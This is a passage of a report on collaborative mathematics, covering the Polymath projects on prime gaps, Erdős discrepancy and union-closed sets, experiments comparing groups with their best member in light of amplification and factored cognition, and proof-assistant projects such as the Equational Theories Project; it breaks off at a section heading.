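In late October 2013, while the participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 700 on H1, which he soon lowered to 600. Maynard had been a graduate student working on closely related problems when Zhang's result came out. He read several of the project's posts while studying Zhang's paper, but he didn't join the project and meant to avoid working on anything too close to it. When he went back to some ideas he'd had several months earlier for modifying the sieve, he saw how to get past the obstacles that had stopped him.

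The older weights depended on divisors of the product of the numbers in the tuple. Maynard's weights treat the divisors of each number separately, so a function of one variable becomes a function of k variables. This extra freedom makes the sieve efficient enough to prove bounded gaps using the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so Maynard did not need the new distribution estimates, which had been the most difficult part of both Zhang's paper and the project's. He also proved that clusters of three, four or any other fixed number of primes occur infinitely often within some bounded distance, which nobody had proved before.

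Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, though his result was slightly weaker than Maynard's, according to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*. The most important new idea of those months came separately to Maynard, who was outside the project, and to Tao, who led it. Neither man, in his own account, traces the idea to the comment threads.

The group's division of labour doesn't fully explain why it missed Maynard's sieve. Like the old sieve, Maynard's takes a distribution estimate and gives a value of k, which the tuple group can use as before. The sieve group could therefore have looked for it without disrupting anyone else's work. But the project's stated aim was to understand Zhang's argument and get the best bound from it, and people following a score that changes daily are probably more likely to look for the next small gain. Maynard had an idea, got stuck, left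 it for months and returned to it, which nobody could do in a tree of contributors who each work for only fifteen minutes.

The group reduced Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000, and Maynard reduced the group's by a factor of less than eight. These factors are a poor measure of who had the better ideas, because much of the group's improvement came from removing slack that Zhang had left in his argument.

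### From 600 to 246

Maynard had not improved his own numerical bounds as far as his method allowed, and he gladly joined a second phase, Polymath8b. The natural plan was to use the first phase's distribution estimates in his sieve, but the group could not improve the bound on H1 this way. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, explains that the estimates reach larger values of q but only those with small prime factors, and that in Polymath's approach this restriction lost more than the larger range gained. The estimates did improve the bounds for clusters of three or more primes.

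The group turned instead to choosing the best weights. For each k, a number M_k measures how efficient the sieve can be. With the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, the weighted average number of primes in the tuple can be brought as close as one likes to M_k / 4, so M_k has to exceed 4. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) gives 3.986 for k = 53 and 4.002 for k = 54 as the values Polymath could guarantee. A tuple of 54 numbers therefore contains a weighted average of about 1.0006 primes, so some such tuples must contain at least two.

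Much of this work was computation. The participants took the code that Maynard had used to test polynomial weights, made it faster and ran it on more powerful machines, which lowered the bound from 600 to 300. Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, became fully active only after Maynard sent him some of the original code.

The group also tried to lower the bound that holds under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the average is M_k / 2 and the threshold drops from 4 to 2. Maynard had used this to lower the bound from 16 to 12, the width of the five-number tuple (0, 2, 6, 8, 12). To reach 8, the width of the four-number tuple (0, 2, 6, 8), the group needed an efficiency above 2 with only four variables. It proved that Maynard's sieve could not reach 2 without modification, so the participants modified it. Over weeks they raised the efficiency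 from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951, still short of 2, and Tao compared the experience to Zeno's paradox.

The "epsilon trick" finally worked. The weight function F(t1, …, tk) is normally zero unless t1 + … + tk is at most 1. The trick extends this limit to 1 + ε, which gives more functions to choose from. But the part of the calculation that counts primes can then use only the region where the other k − 1 variables add up to at most 1 − ε. For a well-chosen ε, the gain is larger than the loss. The efficiency for four variables rose to 2.018 and the conditional bound fell to 8, although the group now had to assume a stronger, generalised form of the conjecture. Further refinements raised the efficiency for three variables above 2 as well, which lowered the conditional bound to 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). Sieves alone cannot go lower because of a known limitation called the parity obstruction.

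Tao writes that "we stumbled upon" the trick and credits no individual. Other accounts of this phase describe people immersed in the whole problem. Nielsen woke up one morning and realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict the parity obstruction. At another point, progress depended on finding the best way to cut a cube into polyhedra, and Tao built a lattice out of his son's construction toys to picture what people were proposing.

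The new methods also improved the unconditional bound a little. A tuple of 50 numbers is too short for the plain sieve, for which Polymath had an efficiency of only 3.936, but it is long enough with the epsilon trick. The narrowest admissible tuple of that length is 246 wide, so the bound became 246. Lowering it further seemed to require enormous amounts of computation, and in early May 2014 the participants declared victory.

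The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. In August 2026 Stadlmann lowered it to 240 by using both the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and the stronger estimates in one sieve. MathWorld lists no AI involvement in that paper, but AI-assisted proofs improved on it within days. OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* gives GPT-6 Astra's proof that H1 is at most 186. The lowest bound so far appears to be 182, from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), which the same model produced with prompting from Romyar Sharifi.

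OpenAI's proof uses the distribution estimates from the first phase of the project, which Maynard had not needed. Polymath8b had already suggested using them to enlarge the range of permissible weights, but noted that the resulting integrals would be difficult to evaluate for tuples of around 50 numbers.

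## Erdős discrepancy and union-closed sets: where the group stalled

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) counts 16 official Polymath projects between 2009 and 2021. Several began with as much energy as the density Hales–Jewett project and then stalled. On each of two problems, the Erdős discrepancy problem and the union-closed sets conjecture, a single mathematician later got further than the group had, so we can see what the group lacked.

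### Balanced, except in twos

Paul Erdős asked whether an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s can have finite discrepancy. A sequence's discrepancy is the largest size reached by any running total of its terms d, 2d, 3d and so on, where d can be any positive whole number. For the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, the running total is always 1 or 0 when d is 1. But when d is 2, every term added is −1, so the totals are −1, −2, −3 and so on, and the discrepancy is infinite.

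The bound can't be as small as 1. A running total that changes by 1 with each term and stays between −1 and 1 must return to 0 after every second term. So, for every step length, the first and second terms have opposite signs, as do the third and fourth, and so on. Suppose term 1 is +1. Then term 2 is −1 and, counting in twos, term 4 is +1. That makes term 3 equal to −1, so term 6 is +1 (counting in threes), term 5 is −1, term 10 is +1 (counting in fives) and term 9 is −1. Term 12 must then be +1, the opposite of term 9, when counting in threes, but −1, the opposite of term 10, when counting in twos, so no sequence of twelve terms can meet this bound.

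With a limit of 2, the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, which took a computer search to establish. With a limit of 3, the longest has at least 130,000 terms.

### What Polymath5 left behind

Polymath5 worked on the problem between 2009 and 2012. Its most useful result, in hindsight, concerned completely multiplicative sequences, in which term m times term n always equals term mn. In such a sequence, the total along the multiples of d is term d times the ordinary running total, so it has the same size. This leaves one running total to track instead of infinitely many.

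The participants used Fourier analysis to show that if any sequence had finite discrepancy, even one that wasn't multiplicative, there would also be a random completely multiplicative sequence whose squared running totals stayed bounded on average. The terms of this random sequence could be any complex numbers of size 1. It would therefore be enough to show that no such random sequence exists.

They also turned the problem into a search for a certificate. This consists of weights c_{m,d} that add up to 1 and weights b_n with an infinite total, none of them negative, such that

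∑ c_{m,d} (x_d + x_{2d} + … + x_{md})² ≥ ∑ b_n x_n²

for all real numbers x_n. If every x_n is +1 or −1, the right-hand side is infinite. The left-hand side is a weighted average of squared running totals, so those totals can't all stay below a limit. Anyone who found explicit weights would have solved the problem, but even the eventual proof doesn't provide any.

The problem is hard partly because some sequences come very close to keeping every total bounded. The pattern +1, −1, 0, repeated forever, has no total larger than 1 along any step length, but the problem doesn't allow zeros. Peter Borwein, Stephen Choi and Michael Coons replaced the zeros by setting term 3 equal to term 1, term 6 to term 2, term 9 to term 3 and so on. The running total after n terms is the number of 1s in n written in base 3. After 13 terms, for example, it is 3, because 13 is 111 in base 3. The total grows without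 limit, but it first reaches 10 after 29,524 terms. A proof has to cover slow-growing sequences like this one as well as the much larger class that behaves more like coin tosses.

### A reader's suggestion

In September 2015 Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved that the discrepancy is always infinite. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Polymath5's reduction leaves only random completely multiplicative sequences to rule out.
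2. Suppose the running totals of such a sequence stay below C in size. The sum of H consecutive terms is the difference between two running totals, so it stays below 2C. Squaring that sum gives H, from each term multiplied by itself, plus the products of different terms. If those products averaged out to about zero, the average square would be about H, which is impossible once H is well above 4C². So nearby terms must be correlated.
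3. By a theorem that Tao had just proved, a version of the Elliott conjecture, this can happen only if the sequence "pretends" to be something simple. At most primes it must nearly agree with a repeating pattern such as +1, −1, 0, perhaps with a slow rotation added.
4. The pretenders resemble the Borwein–Choi–Coons sequence, and an extension of another Polymath5 argument shows that their totals grow without limit too.

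The project therefore supplied the reduction and most of the treatment of the pretenders, while the theorem about correlations came from newer number theory. That theorem depended on very recent results about averages of multiplicative functions over short intervals. *An averaged form of Chowla's conjecture* (2015), which proved an averaged form of Elliott's conjecture, had appeared only in March.

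Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, suggested that results of Elliott's type might bear on the discrepancy problem, and Tao thanks him in the paper. This is close to what Gowers had hoped for when he proposed the Polymath format, a small contribution from one person that lets another make progress. But Tao could use the suggestion because he had taken part in Polymath5 and was already working on conjectures of this kind, and most other readers could not have done much with it. He first showed that the answer would follow from the Elliott conjecture, which nobody had proved, and then proved a version of the conjecture strong enough to finish the argument.

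Elliott made his conjecture in the early 1990s, so a participant in Polymath5 could have noticed its connection to the discrepancy problem. Even then, the group's proof would have depended on an unproved conjecture, and the group would have had to wait for somebody to prove enough of it.

Tao took the reduction from the project's website, where it had been available to anyone for years. A finished part of a proof can evidently remain useful after the group that made it has stopped working, even when nobody involved knows what the remaining parts will be.

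### One element in half the sets

Polymath11 took on the union-closed sets conjecture in 2016. A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two sets in the family is also in the family. In the family {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, for example, each element belongs to two of the three sets. Péter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that if a union-closed family is finite and contains a nonempty set, some element belongs to at least half of its sets. Adding the empty set to the example leaves each element in exactly half of the sets, so the conjecture can't be strengthened to a larger share.

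Mathematicians published more than 50 papers on the union-closed sets conjecture in about 40 years, mostly on special cases and reformulations. For families in general, the best result was that some element belongs to at least a share of the sets proportional to one over the logarithm of their number, which shrinks as the family grows. Nobody could prove that some element always belongs to even one in a million of the sets.

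One version of the conjecture that came up in Polymath11 gives each set a weight. The empty set weighs nothing, and the union of two sets must weigh at least as much as the lighter of the two. The weighted conjecture says that there is always an element whose sets carry at least some fixed positive share of the total weight. If it were true, the same share would hold for ordinary union-closed families. *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (Wang, 2026) shows that no such share exists. Wang builds a chain of families in which each element may be common at the stage that introduces it but is rare at every later one. With r stages, no element's sets carry more than (2r − 1)/r² of the weight, which is just under one per cent for 200 stages. Anyone who tried to prove the original conjecture this way in 2016 was therefore trying to prove something false, a risk the density Hales–Jewett group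 never faced.

### Gilmer and entropy

Justin Gilmer spent most of 2013 on the conjecture while at Rutgers University, and learned mainly why it was hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Long Out of Math, an AI Programmer Cracks a Pure Math Problem* (2023), he decided against an academic career after finishing at Rutgers in 2015, learned to program and went to work on machine learning at Google. He proved in *A constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (November 2022) that some element always belongs to at least one per cent of the sets.

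The proof uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a random choice is. A choice among N equally likely sets has entropy log₂ N, the maximum for any choice among N sets. If two sets, A and B, are chosen independently and uniformly at random from a union-closed family, their union is also in the family, so it can't have more entropy than A. Gilmer showed that if every element were rare, the union would have more entropy than A, which is a contradiction.

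A single element shows why rarity matters. Suppose it belongs to A with probability u, and so to the union with probability 2u − u². If u is 0.1, the union probability is 0.19, and the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 0.70. If u is 0.4, the union probability is 0.64, and the uncertainty falls slightly, from 0.97 bits to 0.94. The two uncertainties are equal when 2u − u² = 1 − u, which gives u = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. In a real family the elements depend on one another, so Gilmer goes through them one at a time, accounting for the earlier ones.

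Gilmer came to entropy while posing related questions and studying counterexamples to variants of the conjecture, according to *Progress on the union-closed conjecture and offsprings in winter 2022-2023* (2023). Other mathematicians quickly improved his constant of 0.01. Before the end of November, Ryan Alweiss, Brice Huang and Mark Sellke, in *Improved Lower Bound for Frankl's Union-Closed Sets Conjecture* (2022), and Will Sawin, in *An improved lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2022), had separately raised it to the break-even point of 0.381966. Zachary Chase and Shachar Lovett reached the same figure, as did Luke Pebody. Sawin also disproved a stronger conjecture by Gilmer that would have implied the full union-closed conjecture.

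Progress then became very slow. Sawin had suggested choosing A and B so that they depend on each other. In December, Cambie (2022) followed this suggestion in *Better bounds for the union-closed sets conjecture using the entropy approach* and reached about 0.38235. *Improving the Lower Bound for the Union-closed Sets Conjecture* (2023) introduced a better kind of dependence. In September 2026, with GPT-6 as a research assistant, Jiang (2026) proved a bound of 0.38288525 in *Entropy bounds and global couplings for union-closed families*. A month later, in *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture*, Costa and Sadhu (2026) improved this bound in the ninth decimal place, also with help from ChatGPT.

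The conjecture was still open at that point. All the work since November 2022 had closed less than one per cent of the remaining gap to one half, and both 2026 papers include a proof that their method cannot get past about 0.38288526. Getting much closer to one half will probably take another idea as different from the existing ones as Gilmer's was from those before it.

### Primes, hot spots and a false proof

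Polymath4 looked for a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance, although guessing numbers at random and testing them works well in practice. The project failed to beat the fastest known method, but it published what *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* calls a modest partial result. Polymath7 took on the "hot spots" conjecture for triangles with three acute angles. Roughly, the conjecture is that if someone heats a flat, insulated plate unevenly and leaves it alone, the hottest point will end up on the edge. The project stalled, but a separate publication used some of its ideas, with permission.

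A crowd did much better when its job was to find a mistake. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a claimed proof that P differs from NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but cannot quickly find them. Mathematicians and computer scientists examined it in blog comments and on the Polymath wiki. Within about two weeks they had found serious errors and largely agreed that these were unlikely to be fixed.

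Reviewing the proof suited a crowd because a single fatal error invalidates a proof. A logician could check the logic while a specialist in random structures checked the probability, and neither had to wait for the other or understand the whole argument. If the proof had been correct, the reviewers would together have had to check every step before anyone could safely believe it. The review still drew on people who had years of training in the relevant fields and knew what the proof was for.

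### Why the projects stalled

According to the same retrospective, projects stalled because promising ideas ran into obstacles that seemed insurmountable and because attention fell below the level needed to keep the work going. These causes are hard to separate, because people drift away from a project when they run out of promising things to try.

Polymath5 probably would not have succeeded with more attention alone. Even if the participants had kept the discussion going after 2012, finishing along Tao's route would have required them to prove a difficult theorem about correlations, from a part of number theory that was about to change a great deal. That is a strong reason to think the project stalled because it lacked a mathematical tool.

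It is much weaker for Polymath11. Claude Shannon had defined entropy in 1948, and by 2016 it was a standard tool in combinatorics, but nobody in the field had thought to compare the entropy of one random set with that of a union. Several people were able to sharpen Gilmer's bound within weeks of seeing his argument, which supports this. By then much of the problem had become an inequality about the entropy of single yes-or-no events. This was a nearly self-contained sub-task that a good analyst could work on without having heard of union-closed families, but before Gilmer nobody knew that the inequality was worth asking about.

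Long effort didn't directly produce the idea either. Gilmer spent a year on the problem at Rutgers without finding it, then thought of it years later, when he knew the problem well but had been away from it. Maynard's sieve similarly came from ideas he had put aside for months. A busy comment thread gives people little chance to leave a problem alone for that long, although they can return to it after the thread has gone quiet.

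Some of the problems may have been too hard for any mathematician at the time. In 2010 Kalai ran Polymath3 on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges a path may need to connect two corners of a many-dimensional solid. In 2015 he started Polymath10 on the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap that must appear in any large enough collection of small sets. Neither project settled its problem, and nobody else did until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released papers that disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and proved the sunflower conjecture. Because lone researchers and small teams also failed for more than a decade, the stalled projects are weak evidence against working in a crowd.

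The same caution applies to Gilmer's success. Polymath11 was one group's attempt in 2016. Everyone else who worked on the conjecture put in far more effort combined, over more than forty years and in many more directions. Even if a Polymath project were more likely than any one mathematician to find the idea, it would still have been more likely to come from someone outside the project.

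## Measuring whether a group outdoes its best member

We don't know what the best member of any Polymath project would have done alone in the same weeks. Gowers and Tao can't now try the density Hales–Jewett theorem by themselves, because both have read the project's comments. Solo successes like Gilmer's and Maynard's are a poor substitute for a direct comparison, since people seldom hear about those who tried alone and failed.

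Two kinds of evidence help show whether a group outdoes its best member. Polymath's comments are still online with names and dates, so researchers can see who wrote what and when. Psychologists can also compare groups directly with people working alone by giving both the same problems, but only on short tasks.

### Twice the people, 2.75 times the posts

For *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues collected the posts from five Polymath projects that led to a published paper. Four were the projects on density Hales–Jewett, finding primes, Erdős discrepancy and prime gaps. The fifth, Polymath15, ran in 2018 and 2019 and bounded a constant connected with the Riemann hypothesis.

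In four of five Polymath projects, the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts. In the fifth, Polymath4, on finding primes, the most active 20 per cent wrote that share. In the project on prime gaps, about 20 people wrote some 2,700 posts, while the other 179 averaged fewer than four each.

People also wrote more when a project was busy. The number of posts per day, smoothed over a week, grew roughly as the number of participants to the power 1.46. When participation doubled, the number of posts therefore rose about 2.75 times, and the average participant wrote 38 per cent more. The exponent ranged from 1.22 for Polymath4 to 1.65 for prime gaps, which corresponds to between 2.3 and 3.1 times the posts for twice the participants. The most active contributors wrote more when more occasional contributors were around, and Gargiulo and colleagues conclude that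 the occasional contributors made the most active ones more productive.

But the number of posts doesn't measure progress. Twice as many people can form about four times as many pairs, so if people mostly reply to each other, posts will grow faster than participation whether or not the group makes progress. Casual conversation would probably show the same curve. Progress may also have increased participation, rather than the reverse. When somebody lowered the bound on prime gaps, onlookers joined in and the regulars had more to write about, so participation and posts could have risen together even if the newcomers contributed nothing. The most active people replied to one another more than a random model predicts, and so did the occasional contributors, so any boost from newcomers must have been fairly indirect.

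### Who changed the subject

To find out who brought in new ideas, the same researchers reduced each post to the mathematical terms in it, using a vocabulary of 25,035 terms, mostly titles of Wikipedia pages. The similarity of two posts is the number of terms they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one post mentions primes, sieves and tuples and another mentions primes, sieves and graphs, they share two terms out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Each post then gets an innovation index

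I = −ξ log ν,

where ν is its average similarity to earlier posts, with a discount for posts further back in time, and ξ is its average similarity to later ones. A post scores highly if it departs from the discussion so far and later posts use its terms.

Gargiulo and colleagues counted the top quarter of posts as innovative. People who together wrote 400 posts would have about 100 innovative ones by chance, so they stand out only if they have more than that.

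| Project | Posts | Contributors | Growth exponent | Who stood out for innovative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density Hales–Jewett (Polymath1) | 1,867 | 118 | 1.30 | The most active core |
| Finding primes (Polymath4) | 545 | 63 | 1.22 | The most active core |
| Erdős discrepancy (Polymath5) | 2,586 | 107 | 1.46 | Occasional contributors |
| Prime gaps (Polymath8) | 3,363 | 199 | 1.65 | The most active core |
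| Polymath15 | 1,021 | 57 | 1.50 | The next most active group |

Word overlap can show that a topic entered the discussion and stayed there, but not that the topic helped. A post that leads everyone to spend two weeks on an approach that fails scores well, and one that finishes a proof in familiar terms may score badly. The formula's discount for time also favours latecomers, because a comment that follows a long silence looks novel whatever its content. Polymath5, where occasional contributors did best, lasted almost three years. Stroinski's suggestion, which did help to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, came three years after the last post in the data.

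Cranshaw and Kittur came closer to measuring progress. They mapped the links among 1,228 comments from the density Hales–Jewett project and ranked the comments by importance to the final proof. Academic seniority did not predict a high rank, and some people who made only a few comments had a large influence. So an occasional contributor can matter, at least when people like Gowers and Tao are reading and can see how to use the idea.

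### Seventy-four minutes with a windmill

Tao also started the mini-polymaths, a series of smaller projects that each opened one International Mathematical Olympiad problem to anyone online. The Polymath1 wiki lists five proofs from the first, in 2009. Unlike research problems, Olympiad problems let us compare the group with individuals, because the contestants, who are school students, work alone. They have four and a half hours for three problems, and some succeed.

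The third mini-polymath concerned a finite set of points in the plane, no three in a straight line. A line passes through one point and turns clockwise around it until it hits another, then turns around that one, and so on forever. The task was to prove that, from some starting position, the line uses every point as a pivot infinitely often.

With an odd number of points, a short solution starts with a line through one point that has equally many points on each side. Whenever the pivot changes, the old pivot joins the side that the new one came from, so the two sides stay equal. After half a turn, the line must be back where it started, facing the other way. Every point off the line has then changed sides, which a point can do only by serving as a pivot.

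Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, report that 27 people solved the problem in 74 minutes, with 174 comments. Martin and Pease sorted the comments by their main activity. Examples made up 33 per cent, conjectures 20 per cent, proof 14 per cent and new concepts 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent were clarifications, cross-references, smiley faces and the like. Some of the examples came from a misunderstanding. The word "windmill" made several people picture a sail sticking out on one side only, so they found counterexamples to a statement that was true.

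So only about 24 comments were mainly about proving anything. The others may still have been useful, since people learn what a problem is about by trying examples. But everyone here could offer an example as soon as they thought of it, whereas in a tree someone has to ask for it first.

The group was quick, but if everyone stayed to the end, it used 33 person-hours on a problem that some contestants solve alone in a morning. At most, it exceeded an individual in the amount of work it did. Research problems seem to leave less for a crowd to do, since fewer people did most of the work in those projects.

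A larger set of records comes from CrowdMath, an online programme in which school students and undergraduates work on unsolved problems with mentors. Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, traced the posts behind 164 results. Just under half, 81, came from a single post. The median was two posts and the longest chain had 25. That doesn't look much like proofs growing out of many small contributions, although a single post may rest on hours of private work or on results from elsewhere in the forum. Other participants sometimes helped by checking, and in 16 of the chains somebody found an error in a claimed proof.

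Someone also has to notice which contributions matter. Kloumann and colleagues tested whether algorithms could pick out the comments that Polymath participants had marked as highlights. The algorithms did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of a comment was a better guide than other people's reactions to it. Muckatira and colleagues gave a related test to six language models, all older than the current best. The models identified the next post in a discussion with 83 to 88 per cent accuracy. They were much worse at recognising what a post contributed. The best scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect, and the models had particular trouble telling a finished proof from partial progress. Mistakes of this kind could seriously harm the result in a tree, where each person passes up only a page or so.

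### Three people who never speak

None of these records includes someone working alone on the same problem for the same amount of time. Experiments can add this comparison, but the result depends on whom the group is compared with. Suppose each person has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem. If three people work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. A trio that works together and succeeds 70 per cent of the time does better than its average member but worse than three people working separately.

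In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, participants got 73.7 per cent of problems right in groups and 56.3 per cent alone, and only one of the 24 did better alone. According to the paper, this isn't evidence that groups are superior, since three people are more likely than one to find an answer for purely statistical reasons. The paper's baseline for a group's chance of success is S = 1 − F^m, where F is one person's chance of failing and m is the number of people. For three people with the average failure rate of 43.7 per cent, the formula gives about 92 per cent. That is probably too high, because people tend to fail on the same problems, but the comparison gives no evidence that working together helped.

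Psychologists therefore often compare a real group with a *nominal group*, the same number of people working alone. A group has a weak advantage if it beats the average member of the nominal group and a strong advantage if it beats the best. The strong advantage is the relevant one for this report, but the test is slightly unfair to real groups. Researchers pick the best member after seeing the scores, so that person's score is partly luck, and people facing an unsolved problem don't know in advance whom to trust.

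In *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014), 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon, first alone and then in groups of about four. The journal version gives results for 79 groups, which on average beat their average member by 9.80 points and their best member by 0.01 points. The margin over the best member varied widely, with many groups beating their best member and roughly as many falling short. The better a group's best member did alone, the less the group improved on that person's score, though part of this must be regression to the mean.

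### When one member can convince the rest

Small groups reliably beat their best member on some problems. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. On each turn the solvers proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters and guessed at part of the code. Groups of three, four or five people needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. Anyone can immediately check the ideas that help solve this kind of puzzle. For example, the ten letters must add up to 45, so asking for their sum reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. Only one member has to think of this for the others to see that it works, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

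*The Task Space* describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Each group was compared with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone. Groups beat the nominal group's average member in 93 per cent of conditions, but beat its best member in only 26 per cent, and on five of the 20 tasks. The groups' results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60 per cent better.

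The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show an answer to be correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral dilemmas. Making words from letters and writing advertisements both take some imagination, but groups beat their best member only at making words. Anyone can confirm that a word is English, but the people writing advertisements got caught up in discussing whether an ad was appealing. The experimenters didn't vary these features of the tasks independently, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

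In the tasks that favoured groups, people could usually check the final answer. This is awkward for amplification, which is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check as a whole. Its defenders can reply that people only need to be able to check each step in the tree, but these results don't show that groups would keep their advantage if people could check only the parts.

Some of the advantages are also less impressive than they sound. Groups asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately at that individual's level could have produced three times that individual's total if they didn't repeat each other.

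### Faster, not better

Amplification is for hard problems, so it matters whether groups gain more as a task gets harder. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,200 people, who assigned imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students out of adjacent rooms. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task harder without changing what kind of task it was. Everyone first worked alone, and then the researchers randomly assigned people to work either in groups or alone. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on the harder versions, but not on the easier ones.

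Efficiency here combines the quality of a solution with the time taken to reach it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, the groups' gain in speed outweighed a loss in quality as the tasks got harder, making them more efficient. Their solutions were better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals working alone. *The Task Space* also included room assignment, and there too groups beat their average member but not their best.

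Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, used the same task over video calls and got nearly the opposite result. Trios did better than individuals on easy versions, averaging 100 per cent against 94. On hard versions they scored 90 per cent against 94, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Nederhand and colleagues suspect that some members left the work to the person sharing a screen. The experiment had only 85 participants, with seven trios at each level of difficulty, and it didn't compare groups with their best member, so it is weak evidence against the earlier result. It does suggest that the benefit of working in a group depends on how people communicate.

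In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020) compared pairs with individuals on an online citizen-science task, identifying animals in photographs from a wildlife park. In most situations the pairs did no better than individuals, and the time lost to coordination outweighed the help of a partner, even one with expert training.

People can also build on each other's work without any discussion. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared chains of people, each starting from the previous person's solution, with groups whose members worked independently and submitted the best of their solutions. Which arrangement did better depended on how skilled the people were and how complex the problem was.

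The experiments provide little evidence about whether a group can go beyond what any member could conceive, because they last minutes or hours, and a capable member with more time could often catch up. Every member also sees the whole problem. Anyone in a room-assignment group could see all the students and rules, so whoever thought of moving a student could check at once whether the move broke a rule elsewhere. In factored cognition, as in Ought's trials, each person sees only part of the problem. If the room assignment were divided this way, someone who knew about only one room could suggest an excellent occupant for it without knowing that the same student was needed more next door.

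## Equational theories and the fifth busy beaver number: collaboration with machine-checked proofs

The prime-gaps project relied on people like Gergely Harcos and Emmanuel Kowalski, who checked other contributors' arguments line by line. Proof assistants, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), can do most of this work. They are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, a project can use the result without anyone rereading the argument or trusting, or even knowing, its author.

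A small core program called the kernel takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Contributors can produce the proof however they like, by hand or with other software, because the kernel rejects any proof with a mistaken step. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Somebody still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

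Two recent projects combined proof assistants with large groups of volunteers. Both split their problem into millions of pieces, so they are much closer to factored cognition than Polymath's comment threads were.

### Twenty-two million questions

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which concerns magmas, in September 2024. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. An equational law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second.

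The commutative law does not imply the associative law, and a table with four entries is enough to prove it. The table defines an operation ◇ on the set {0, 1}, where x ◇ y is 0 when x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, whereas 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1.

There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Pairing each law with every other, in both orders, gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications, and the project set out to prove or refute all of them. Deciding each one is a self-contained sub-task with a yes-or-no answer.

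*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a final count of about 8.2 million true implications and 13.9 million false ones. Tables like the one above refuted most of the false ones. A computer checked all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements in 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of them refuted 13.6 million implications. So few tables were enough because each refutes many implications at once. For example, a table that satisfies 1,000 of the laws but not the other 3,694 refutes 3,694,000 implications.

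There are too many five-element tables to try them all, so contributors searched among larger tables of a convenient form. One example uses the remainders on division by 11, with x ◇ y = x + 7y. This magma obeys the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), because the right-hand side is 56x + 99y, which leaves the same remainder as x. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the magma doesn't obey the law x = x ◇ x, and the first law can't imply the second.

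For the true implications, contributors mostly used automated theorem provers, which are not language models and search for a proof by applying rules of logic. These programs can contain bugs, so contributors wrote scripts to translate their output into Lean. They didn't need to prove every implication separately. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of every operation turns one true implication into another. Direct proofs of 10,657 implications were enough to establish all 8.2 million true ones, and 586,925 refutations were enough for the false ones. Separate programs derived the remaining answers from these, so the full result also depends on those programs being correct.

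More than fifty people contributed, some of them without graduate training in mathematics. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it, and software prevented anyone else from claiming it. The software also checked each submitted proof, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it. According to Bolan and colleagues, people could work on a few implications with a single technique and did not need to understand anyone else's contribution.

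The maintainers did need to understand the rest of the project. They created the tasks, reviewed the definitions and helped people who got stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior researchers on a large experiment. Checking took much less of their time than it would have in a Polymath project.

### The last two dozen

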